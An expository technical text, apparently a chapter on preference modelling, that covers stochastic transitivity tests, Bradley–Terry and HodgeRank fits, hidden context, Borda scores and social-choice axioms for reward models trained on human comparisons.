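Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if at least half choose A over B and at least half choose B over C, then at least half choose A over C. Song and colleagues note that a utility function can agree with every majority exactly when this condition holds. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of worms choosing between odours, also uses two stricter versions. In moderate stochastic transitivity, A must beat C at least as often as the smaller of the rates at which A beats B and B beats C. In strong stochastic transitivity, A must beat C at least as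 often as the larger of those rates.

The triangle inequality starts from a different idea. Suppose every answer comes from a consistent ordering of the outcomes, but the ordering varies from one answer to the next, either because different people are answering or because one person's priorities shift. Then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Any mixture of orderings satisfies P(A above B) + P(B above C) − P(A above C) ≤ 1 because each ordering does. In a single ordering, each probability is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either of the first two statements is false, the sum is still at most 1. The sum for a mixture is an average of the sums for its orderings, so it is also at most 1. For up to five outcomes, the converse holds too, so if every triple satisfies the inequality,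 some mixture of orderings reproduces all the percentages. Larger sets need further inequalities. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied this test to people who chose between the same five items up to 15 times per pair.

The Bradley–Terry model imposes the strictest condition. Log-odds must add up along any chain, so the log-odds of A over C must equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. The percentages for A over B and B over C therefore determine the percentage for A over C exactly.

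| Condition | If A beats B 60% and B beats C 60%, A must beat C | If 70% and 80% | If 90% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | at least 20% | at least 50% | at least 80% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60% | at least 70% | at least 90% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
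| Bradley–Terry | exactly 69% | exactly 90% | exactly 99% |

In the first two rows, neither condition implies the other. The triangle inequality is looser than weak stochastic transitivity when the percentages are near 50% and stricter when they are near 100%. From the third row down, each condition implies all the ones above it.

Strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever people choose by comparing one utility function plus identically distributed random noise, whatever the shape of the noise. The chance of choosing an outcome then depends only on its utility lead, and if A is preferred to B and B to C, A's lead over C is at least as large as either of the other two leads. Thurstone's full model guarantees only the moderate version, because it lets the noise differ between outcomes and be correlated. In that model, the normal score of each percentage is the utility gap divided by the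 spread of the difference between two impressions. The gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps, and the spread for A and C is at most the sum of the other two spreads, so the normal score for A over C can't be lower than both of the others.

### Longer menus and gambles

The Bradley–Terry formula extends naturally to menus of three or more outcomes, with each outcome's share of the choices proportional to e^u. This implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is on the menu. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on this property in 1959.

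The formula should fail when two options are nearly identical. Suppose 70% choose A over B, and the hospital then adds B′, which is also three years without pain but with a different doctor. If B′ is as good as B, the formula gives A 54% of the choices and B and B′ 23% each. More plausibly, the people who wanted to avoid pain would split between the two doctors, and A would keep its 70%. This problem can't be detected in pairwise data, where every menu has two items. It would appear only when someone used the fitted utilities to predict choices from a longer list.

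Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences between gambles to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to satisfy independence. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The standard gamble relies on continuity and independence. These four axioms guarantee utilities whose expected value ranks every gamble.

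The best-known violation comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who proposed two choices in 1953. In the first, a person can have 100 million francs for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, the options are an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain sum in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies

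u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.89 · u(100), and so 0.11 · u(100) > 0.10 · u(500).

The second choice implies that 0.10 · u(500) is greater than 0.11 · u(100), so no utilities can satisfy both choices. The two choices differ only in the outcome in the remaining 89% of cases, where both options give 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. By the independence axiom, that shared outcome shouldn't affect which option is preferred.

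People who choose this way may well have a transitive ranking of all four gambles, in which case their pairwise comparisons would pass every test in the table. They can also defend their choices with Broome's rule for distinguishing outcomes. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain fortune is arguably worse than ending up with nothing after a long shot, and if these are different outcomes, the choices no longer conflict. A researcher would then have to estimate a separate utility for each outcome.

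### A case that one utility function can't explain

The Bradley–Terry model fitted one case in the previous section badly. With 100 annotators per question, 70% chose A over B and 80% chose B over C, but only 60% chose A over C.

The majorities still give the order A, B, C, so weak stochastic transitivity holds, but the strong and moderate versions fail. The first two log-odds still add up to 2.23, but the log-odds of 60% are only 0.41, which is 1.83 too low. If these percentages are exact, neither a single utility function with identically distributed noise nor Thurstone's full model can produce them.

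A mixture of orderings can. The triangle inequality gives 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.9, which is below 1. Here is one pool of annotators that would produce exactly these percentages:

- 60% care most about length of life and rank the outcomes A, B, C.
- 20% put freedom from pain first, then length of life, and rank them B, C, A.
- 10% put being at home first, then length of life, and rank them C, A, B.
- 10% put being at home first, then freedom from pain, and rank them C, B, A.

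All of these annotators are consistent, and none chooses at random. But the same three percentages would also come from a pool in which 50% of annotators rank the outcomes ABC, 20% BCA, 20% CAB and 10% BAC. Three percentages can't determine the sizes of six possible groups. A researcher can count the groups directly by having each annotator answer all three questions and recording who gave which answers.

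### Separating the part a utility explains

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced a method now known as HodgeRank, which measures how badly comparisons violate consistency. It uses the Hodge decomposition from the previous section to measure the size of the cyclic part. They compare the problem to pricing goods from exchange rates. Consistent prices exist only if a trader who exchanges one good for another, and so on around a loop back to the first, ends up with what they started with.

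With log-odds, a trip around the patient's three outcomes gives

0.85 (A over B) + 1.39 (B over C) − 0.41 (C over A) = 1.83.

If a utility function fit the observed log-odds exactly, the total would be zero. HodgeRank finds the utilities whose gaps minimise the sum of squared differences from the observed log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. With three equally weighted pairs, this spreads the total evenly, 0.61 to each pair.

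| Pair | Observed log-odds | Utility part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| A over C | 0.41 | 1.01 | −0.61 |

The utility gaps are 0.24 between A and B and 0.78 between B and C. They predict that 56%, 69% and 73% will choose the better outcome in the three pairs, close to the 57%, 67% and 73% from the maximum-likelihood fit in the previous section. The cyclic part accounts for about 40% of the sum of squared log-odds. The majorities in this example still rank A, B and C consistently, so the cyclic part can be large even when the majorities don't form a cycle.

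When annotators have compared every pair, checking all the triangles is enough to establish consistency. When some pairs are missing, every triangle can be consistent while a longer loop is not, and Jiang and colleagues give an example with a loop of six. They therefore separate the cyclic remainder into a local part, made of triangles, and a global part, made of longer loops. Suppose a crowd of gourmets has no clear ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first. The inconsistency would be mostly local, so a utility function could rank the groups reliably, though its order within each group would mean little.

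A practical weakness of HodgeRank on log-odds is that if everyone chooses the same outcome in some pair, the log-odds are infinite, so the researcher has to adjust the counts first.

### Telling a cyclic part from chance

Even if people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, a finite sample will leave some cyclic remainder. The patient's original percentages (70, 80 and 90) left a remainder of 0.04. Jiang and colleagues call the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, but they gave no formal procedure for deciding when it is too large, as Singh and Davidov observe.

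A rough test for three outcomes is to compare the loop total with its standard error. The variance of an observed log-odds is about 1 / (n · p · (1 − p)), where n is the number of answers and p is the observed proportion. In the failing case, with 100 answers per pair, the three variances add up to 0.15, so the standard error of the loop total is 0.39. The total of 1.83 is 4.7 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance only a few times in a million. With ten answers per pair, the same percentages would put the total only 1.5 standard errors from zero, which could easily happen by chance.

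The other conditions need to be checked separately. The 20-point shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 10-point shortfall from the moderate version has a standard error of about 7, so it could be chance. A hundred answers per pair are therefore enough to reject identically distributed noise, but not Thurstone's full model.

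Singh and Davidov developed a test for larger sets, mainly for answers that are continuous scores. It adds up the squared differences between each pair's average score and the gap between its fitted utilities, then compares the total with what noise alone would produce. In simulations with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and a small cyclic part, their test detected the cyclic part 82% of the time, against 8% for Kendall and Smith's count of loops. Counting loops misses most of these cases because a cyclic part often distorts the percentages without reversing any majority. Applied to nine seasons of professional basketball in the United States, Singh and Davidov's test rejected a single scale of team strength in every season.

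A test can detect cyclic preferences only if the comparisons contain loops. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, some set of utilities fits perfectly. Data for reward models are often even sparser. Developers who fit a reward model to such data assume transitivity and can't check that assumption with the same data.

Passing the tests doesn't always indicate coherent preferences either, since a group of annotators who all guess will satisfy every condition in the table. Song and colleagues had 20 language models choose between gambles and varied the temperature, a setting that at high values flattens a model's choice probabilities towards 50%. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, the average number of test conditions that satisfied the triangle inequality increased from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. They attribute this to the flattening rather than to more coherent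 preferences.

### Violations beyond sampling noise

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, test strong stochastic transitivity without assuming a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone curve. They rank the outcomes by Borda score. For each triple in that order, they measure how far the percentage preferring the first outcome to the third falls below the larger of two others: the percentage preferring the first to the second and the percentage preferring the second to the third. If it doesn't fall below, the shortfall counts as zero. The test statistic is the average shortfall over all triples.

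To find out how large this average shortfall would be by chance, they fit a curve that predicts each percentage from the difference in Borda scores. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve and count how often the simulated shortfall is at least as large as the real one.

In the patient's failing case, A is preferred to B in 70% of answers, B to C in 80% and A to C in 60%, and the shortfall is 20 points. The Borda scores of A, B and C are 0.65, 0.55 and 0.30, so the differences are 0.10 for A–B, 0.25 for B–C and 0.35 for A–C. The best-fitting curve that never falls as the difference grows is flat at 70%. In datasets simulated from this curve, with 100 answers per pair, the shortfall averages about 4 points and reaches 20 in only two or three datasets in a thousand. The method is approximate because differences in Borda score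 track differences in utility well only when the utilities are fairly close together.

Chawla and colleagues ran the test on seven language models, which compared 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people to sacrifice in Moral Machine dilemmas (an online survey about self-driving cars). Nearly every combination of model and task showed more violations than chance would produce. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations persisted when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for one model on city populations to 9 points for another on the Moral Machine.

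Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility, however noisy, can explain these choices. That is true only if the noise is independent and identically distributed across items, as they assume. They call models with such noise "random utility models", but economists often use the term for any model in which the utilities vary at random. Under this broader definition, a random utility model is a mixture of orderings and has to satisfy only the triangle inequality. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from a mixture.

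Their own explanation is a mixture model in which each answer comes from one of up to five Bradley–Terry utility functions or, with some probability, from a coin flip. They summarise the result as an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π ln π), where π is the share of answers from each utility function. Two equal shares give 2, and shares of 99% and 1% give 1.06.

When fitted to human answers from the Moral Machine, the model has an effective number of components of 2.57, with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest component favors saving children and pregnant women, while the second favors saving doctors, executives and others of high status over children and pregnant women. The shares are of answers, not people, because the model doesn't use respondents' identities.

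Chawla and colleagues report results of the transitivity test only for language models, so the figure of 2.57 doesn't show that human choices fail it. They also report only language-model results for whether the mixture predicted held-out comparisons better than a single utility function. For people, the evidence is that a mixture model assigned substantial weight to more than one ordering. That is plausible in a worldwide survey on moral questions, but a direct test would be better. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* reports that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce in laboratory studies.

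Several orderings can come from confusion rather than from several sets of values. City populations have a right answer, yet one model's largest component ranked Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two smaller components ranked it third. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Human annotators could presumably produce the same pattern if some of them misread a question in the same way.

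Every mixture of Bradley–Terry models satisfies the triangle inequality, so a violation rules out the mixture explanation. Song and colleagues tested the inequality on language models' choices between gambles, and most of the models usually satisfied it. Gemma 3 27B satisfied it in only five or six of 30 conditions, so no mixture of consistent orderings can account for its choices in the others.

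### When the context varies

All these conditions apply within a single context. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model fits if and only if there is a positive number h(x, y) for each outcome *y* in each context *x* such that the odds of choosing *y* over *y′* equal h(x, y) / h(x, y′). The utility is the logarithm of h. This condition doesn't relate h in one context to h in another, so annotators can be perfectly consistent about both the 35-year-old parent and the 88-year-old while having opposite preferences in the two contexts.

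If the context is irrelevant, the log-odds for every pair of outcomes must also be the same in every context. One can test this by asking the same questions in both contexts, for example by having 100 annotators answer each question about each patient, and comparing the answers pair by pair.

| Pair | Parent of 35 | Patient of 88 | Difference in log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.30 |
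| B over C | 80% | 73% | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| A over C | 90% | 65% | 1.58 | 0.39 |

Dividing each difference by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up gives a total of 35. If the patient's age and family did not affect the answers, this total would follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each pair, and would exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty. With ten answers per question, the same percentages would give a total of 3.5, so a study that small could easily miss the effect. The calculation assumes independent answers, so the researcher has to adjust it if the same people judge both patients.

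This test works even if no utility function exists in either context. When the Bradley–Terry model fits in each one, a more sensitive test is to fit a single set of utilities to both contexts, then a separate set to each, and check whether the separate sets fit better by more than chance would allow. Bradley and Terry used this method to compare their two judges of roast pork.

Unequal log-odds don't always mean different preferences, because less careful answers about the older patient would also move the log-odds toward zero. That could explain why the share choosing A over C drops from 90% to 65%, but not why the majority switches sides between A and B.

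The researcher can run this test only if the data record which patient each answer was about. Otherwise, the two sets of answers merge into 200 per pair, with 55% choosing A over B, 76.5% choosing B over C and 77.5% choosing A over C. The log-odds for the first two pairs add up to only 0.14 more than the log-odds for the third, with a standard error of 0.28. The merged answers therefore pass the Bradley–Terry test, although most annotators would choose A for one patient and B for the other.

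## What one utility function means when contexts are pooled

A developer who had only the merged answers about the two patients would fit one utility function to them and see nothing wrong. The fit ranks A first, then B, then C, which is the order most annotators gave for the parent. It produces that order only because half of the answers were about the parent. If the parent's share had been below about 36%, a threshold nobody chose, the same procedure would have ranked B first.

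### Why the fit ranks outcomes by Borda score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general analysis of such a fit. In its model, each answer comes from a hidden context z that occurs with a fixed probability. An outcome a has utility u(a, z) in that context, and the annotator chooses the outcome with the higher utility, or flips a coin if they are equal. The learning procedure receives the choice but not z. Ties aside, the share of answers that favour a over b is therefore the share of contexts in which a is better. The context can also be a passing error of judgment, so the simplest version of Thurstone's model is a special case.

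If annotators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit provably ranks the outcomes by Borda score, the average probability that an outcome is chosen over the others. The proof assumes unlimited answers, a separate utility for each outcome, and a finite best fit, which a small penalty on large utilities guarantees.

The reason is that only total wins affect the fit, as the patient example showed earlier. Write p_ij for the share of annotators who choose outcome i over outcome j. At the maximum of the likelihood, the derivative with respect to each utility is zero, which gives

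Σⱼ p_ij = Σⱼ 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j)).

The left side is the outcome's observed number of wins, and the right side is the number that the fitted utilities predict. For outcome A in the patient example, both are 160 wins out of 200 comparisons.

Adding ½ to both sides, as if each outcome had also tied with itself, makes the right side F(u_i), where F(t) is the sum of 1 / (1 + e^−(t − u_j)) over all outcomes j. F is the same increasing function for every outcome, so an outcome with more total wins must have a higher utility. When every pair comes up equally often, more total wins also means a higher Borda score.

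*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching of win totals back to Zermelo, whose version assumed that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The argument above doesn't use that assumption, so it also covers pooled choices that no single utility function could have produced. Halpern and colleagues also give a version for AI training, where the outcomes are answers to one request. If both answers in each comparison are random draws from the same source, an answer's Borda score is its chance of beating another draw. When the source is the AI system itself, the reward model ranks answers by how often they beat the answers the system already gives.

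### A mild majority and a minority in need

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, using feedback from its customers. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users mildly prefer not to see the information, with a utility of 1 for hiding it and 0 for showing it. The other 20% need it badly, with a utility of 10 for showing it and 0 for hiding it. The average utilities are

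- showing the information: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2
- hiding the information: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

But 80% of the answers favour hiding the grant, so the fitted utility of hiding it is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Training on this utility function would teach the chatbot to hide it. With only two outcomes, ranking by Borda score is the same as majority rule.

The answers would be the same whether the information were worth 2 or 1,000 to the students who need it. But hiding it has the higher average utility only if that value is below 4, and showing it is better above 4. If the chatbot knew each student's income, it could show the information only to those who want it, instead of choosing one option for everyone.

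Unlike average utility, Borda score ignores the size of utility differences within a context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an outcome's Borda score is, up to rescaling, the share of outcomes it beats in each context, averaged over contexts. A utility of 10 and a utility of 3 count the same if each is the highest in its context. Borda score therefore gives too little weight to people with a lot at stake, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues point out could be dangerous to satisfy.

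### Adding an outcome can reverse two others

With three outcomes, the Borda order can differ from the majority's preference as well as from average utility. Suppose people rank the outcomes X, Y, Z in context 1, which produces 60% of the answers, and Y, Z, X in context 2, which produces the other 40%.

| | Chosen over X | Chosen over Y | Chosen over Z | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
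| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

If annotators had compared only X and Y, the fitted utility of X would have been 0.41 higher than that of Y. With Z included, the fitted utilities are 1.55 for Y, 1.24 for X and 0 for Z, so Y comes first. These utilities predict that 42% of people will choose X over Y, but 60% actually do. Everyone in both contexts prefers Y to Z, so Z is nobody's first choice. Including it still puts Y ahead of X, because X beats Z only 60% of the time, and Y's larger margin over Z more than makes up for its loss to X.

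The order also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves this for any choices that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators compare X with Y more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, X comes first again.

Near-copies can have the same effect. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of X, and people split evenly between any two versions of it. X's Borda score is then 0.54 and Y's is 0.52, so X ranks first again, although no one's preferences have changed. This matters in AI training because a system often produces the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers that have many similar answers, so that a paraphrase shares the weight of its original. The developer still has to decide how to measure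 the distance between answers.

### When the fit does follow average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the fit to rank outcomes by average utility. An outcome's utility in a context is its average plus a deviation. The condition is that the deviations are independent across outcomes, have the same distribution for every outcome, and can differ by small amounts. An outcome with a higher average then does at least as well against every other outcome as one with a lower average, so its Borda score is higher. The condition guarantees only the order, because the gaps between the fitted utilities also depend on the shape of the deviations' distribution.

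This is plausible when hidden context means slips of attention, which might affect any outcome equally. It is much less plausible when people have different needs. In the grant example, the deviation for showing the information is +8 for one student in five and −2 for the rest. For hiding it, they are −0.8 and +0.2. The deviations for showing are ten times as large as those for hiding, and the two aren't independent because the same students account for both.

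One might hope that a weaker condition would be enough, namely that in every pair the majority prefers the outcome with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues rule this out with an example much like X, Y and Z:

| Share of answers | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

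Majority choices rank the outcomes in the same order as their average utilities, with 60% choosing a over b, 60% choosing a over c, and 90% choosing b over c. But the Borda scores are 0.6 for a, 0.65 for b and 0.25 for c, so the fit ranks b first, even though a's average utility is more than twice b's.

### Why no method can always recover average utility

A better fitting procedure would not solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no procedure can always recover even the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, however many answers it gets. The proof needs only two outcomes and two equally likely contexts. Outcome A has utility 0 in both. Now consider two possible worlds:

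- In the first, B has utility 3 in one context and −1 in the other, for an average of 1.
- In the second, B has utility 1 in one context and −3 in the other, for an average of −1.

B is better on average in the first world and A is better in the second. But exactly half the answers favour B in both worlds, so any deterministic procedure must give the same result in both, and that result is wrong in at least one of them.

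This proof assumes that people always choose the outcome they prefer, but the problem remains if they choose less consistently when the utility gap is small, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Halpern and colleagues report that average utility can be recovered from the overall percentage choosing each outcome only if the chance of choosing an outcome rises linearly with its utility lead. Suppose a quarter of people choose A over B 95% of the time and the rest choose A 35% of the time, so that A is chosen half the time overall. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group favours A by 2.94 and the second favours B by 0.62, which puts A ahead by 0.27 on average. Swapping A and B also gives an even split but puts B ahead by 0.27, so the split doesn't show which outcome has the higher average utility.

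Even so, noise makes the worst case less bad, because people with more at stake answer more reliably. Halpern and colleagues describe a bound for utilities between 0 and 1, where the log-odds of choosing one outcome over another are η times the utility gap. The best outcome's average utility can be many times the Borda winner's, but the ratio grows no faster than η². No method that takes a single comparison from each person can guarantee a ratio much below η/2. As η grows, people's choices become more consistent and reveal less about how much they care.

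All of these results rest on the assumption that utilities in different contexts share a scale, since otherwise their average has no meaning. Comparisons within each context can't establish that scale, as the example of the two patients showed. A developer who wants to maximise average utility therefore needs both the choices and a way to compare how much is at stake for different people.

### Consistent contexts can produce a cycle

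Pooling can also produce majorities that no utility function can represent. Suppose a third of annotators care most about length of life and rank the patient's outcomes A, B, C. Another third put freedom from pain first and rank them B, C, A. The last third put being at home first and rank them C, A, B. Each group is consistent, but two thirds of all annotators choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A.

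This is a Condorcet cycle. All three Borda scores are 0.5, so the fit gives the outcomes equal utilities, as it would if the annotators had no preferences.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that if at least three annotators each rank the answers to a request at random, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. When all rankings are equally likely, three annotators produce a cycle among three answers only one time in 18, but with many answers there are many more triples in which a cycle can occur.

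The result also covers rankings that are not all equally likely, but it treats annotators' rankings as random draws. Real annotators mostly agree that a correct answer is better than gibberish, so cycles that include both good and bad answers are unlikely. A cycle among a few nearly equal answers matters less than one among the best candidates.

The Bradley–Terry fit can disagree with the majorities even when they contain no cycle. In the example with X, Y and Z, the majorities rank the outcomes in that order, so a utility function that represents the majorities exists, but the fit ranks the outcomes Y, X, Z.

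Nash learning from human feedback looks for a way of choosing outcomes, possibly at random, that no other way would beat in more than half of comparisons. It does this without reducing the comparisons to one utility function. In the cycle above, it would choose each outcome a third of the time. In the example with X, Y and Z, it would always choose X, which beats both others, even though 40% of people rank X last.

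### What voting theory requires

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, judges voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the result ranks it higher.
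- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences in all pairs form a ranking, and the allowed utility functions can produce that ranking, the result is that ranking.

A Bradley–Terry fit fails the second axiom even when every outcome has its own utility, as X, Y and Z show. It satisfies the first because, if everyone prefers one outcome to another, anyone who ranks the worse one above a third outcome also ranks the better one above it, so the better one has the higher Borda score.

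Ge and colleagues show that even Pareto optimality can fail when the utility is a weighted sum of features. This can happen when the annotators' own preferences are weighted sums of the same features, so that the features include everything the annotators care about. Under mild conditions, the failure affects every method that minimises a convex penalty for disagreeing with annotators, including fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

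As a small example of the same idea, suppose we describe AI answers by their detail and warmth. Seventy percent of annotators value the two equally, and the other 30% want less detail and don't care about warmth. Answer P has detail 2 and warmth 1, Q has 1 and 1, and R has 0 and 0. A fourth answer, R′, has slightly less detail than R and slightly more warmth, and the gain in warmth is 1.5 times the loss of detail. Everyone prefers R′ to R, because the larger group gains more warmth than it loses detail and the smaller group wants less detail.

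If annotators compare all six pairs equally often, the best-fitting weights are about 0.44 per unit of detail and 0.20 per unit of warmth. R′ therefore gets a lower utility than R, even though everyone prefers R′. The fitted function gives detail about twice as much weight as warmth, although nobody values detail more than warmth. This happens because the same two weights have to fit all six comparisons, and R and R′ differ too little for their comparison to affect the weights much.

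A more flexible utility function doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They restore it for linear utilities, under further assumptions, by requiring that the differences between compared answers all have the same size and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. Real datasets are unlikely to meet this condition, and majority consistency can fail even when they do.

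These failures may matter less in practice than they seem to. In both papers' constructions, the two misordered answers are nearly identical, so choosing the worse one makes little difference. Complete agreement is also rare among many annotators, so Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. A reward model could then prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than another.

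#### A rule that satisfies both axioms

Ge and colleagues offer an alternative called leximax Copeland subject to PO. An outcome's Copeland score is the number of other outcomes it beats by a majority. The rule considers only rankings that some weighted sum of features can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it puts the outcome with the highest possible Copeland score first, then does the same for second place, and so on. It satisfies both axioms, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking can never make it lose. In the example with X, Y and Z, the Copeland scores are 2, 1 and 0, so X comes first if any eligible ranking puts it there.

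Applying the rule requires knowing which outcome the majority prefers in every pair, and which preferences are unanimous. Data for reward models rarely contain enough answers for this, though Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the missing preferences by sampling or from a model of each annotator. They describe their results as theoretical and don't claim that using the rule would produce better AI systems. The rule also uses only the direction of each majority, so a 51% majority counts the same as a 99% one.

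Some developers already use something close to Copeland scores. Halpern and colleagues note that several prominent projects replaced conflicting answers to the same comparison with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. If each outcome has its own utility, the fitted utilities then rank outcomes by Copeland score instead of Borda score.

### The case for Borda

Putting Y above X is arguably a reasonable compromise, because Y is everyone's first or second choice while 40% of people rank X last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over intense support from part of the population, so it tends to avoid outcomes that many people strongly object to. The standard criticism is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

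Borda also works with limited data. Many voting rules give each outcome points for its place in each person's ranking, such as one point for each first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is essentially the only such rule that can be computed from just the percentage of people who prefer each outcome in a pair. The others require information about how individuals ranked the outcomes, which anonymous comparisons don't record.

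These arguments support Borda for settling disagreements between people, but they are much weaker when the hidden context is a fact about the situation. If X is best for the parent and Y is best for the 88-year-old, a doctor should give each patient the better treatment for them rather than one acceptable for both. Even where a compromise is appropriate, someone should choose it deliberately. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that reward models apply a voting rule even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

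### An incentive to misreport

If people know how their answers will be combined, some can get a result they prefer by answering falsely. Suppose the two contexts in the X, Y and Z example are two groups of people. The larger group wants X, but Y comes first because everyone chooses Y over Z. If just over a third of the larger group claim to prefer Z to Y, Y's Borda score falls below X's score of 0.6, and X wins.

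If everyone in the larger group does this, the scores become 0.6 for X, 0.5 for Z and 0.4 for Y. The smaller group likes X least and can stop it from winning by also claiming to prefer Z to Y. Z's score then rises to 0.7 and Z wins, even though everyone actually prefers Y to Z.

Voting theorists have long known that Borda creates this incentive, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that it carries over to training AI systems on human feedback. Replacing Borda would not remove it. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule chooses one winner without randomness, and any of three or more outcomes could win, people can sometimes gain by answering falsely unless one person decides the result alone.

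How much this matters depends on who the annotators are. A paid worker who compares answers to strangers' questions has little reason to care which answers the system learns to give, and may not know which other pairs are in the dataset. Annotators have more to gain if they are customers rating a product they use, members of a group with a stake in how an AI system discusses it, or patients and hospital staff helping to set the weights for organ transplants.

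### Three meanings of an even split

The percentages also don't show why people disagree. Suppose half of the annotators choose A over B. Each annotator might waver, choosing A on some occasions and B on others. Half might consistently prefer A and the other half B. Or they might all have no preference and pick at random because the question requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that researchers can't use anonymous forced choices to distinguish these cases, however many answers they collect.

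A developer would want to respond differently to each case. If people are wavering, averaging many answers makes sense. If people fall into two camps, the system could give different answers to different users. If people have no preference, the developer could ask a clearer question or leave the pair out.

An uneven split is nearly as ambiguous. If 70% choose A, anywhere from none to 60% of all annotators could have no preference. At the upper limit, half of the 60% would pick A at random and the other 40% of annotators would always choose it, which adds up to 70%.

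#### What repeated questions reveal

Asking the same people twice separates firm disagreement from the other two cases. Each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1. Let m be the average answer a person would give if asked many times, which is 1 if they always choose A, −1 if they always choose B, and 0 if they choose each half the time. Across all annotators, m has mean μ and variance τ. Saravanan and colleagues call τ persistent disagreement, because it measures the differences between people that remain after each person's wavering averages out.

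The product of two answers is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is (1 − average product) / 2. Answers from two random people are independent, and their product averages μ². For two answers from the same person, the product averages m², and the average of m² over everyone is μ² + τ. Therefore

- chance that two people disagree = (1 − μ²) / 2
- chance that one person gives two different answers = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2
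- difference between the two = τ / 2.

For example, suppose half the annotators choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Then m is 0.6 or −0.6, μ is 0 and τ is 0.36. Two random people disagree 50% of the time. One person asked twice gives different answers 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The difference is 18 percentage points, which is half of τ.

| What lies behind a 50–50 split | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Would abstain if allowed |
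|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers evenly | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two camps that waver (80% and 20%) | 50% | 32% | 0% |
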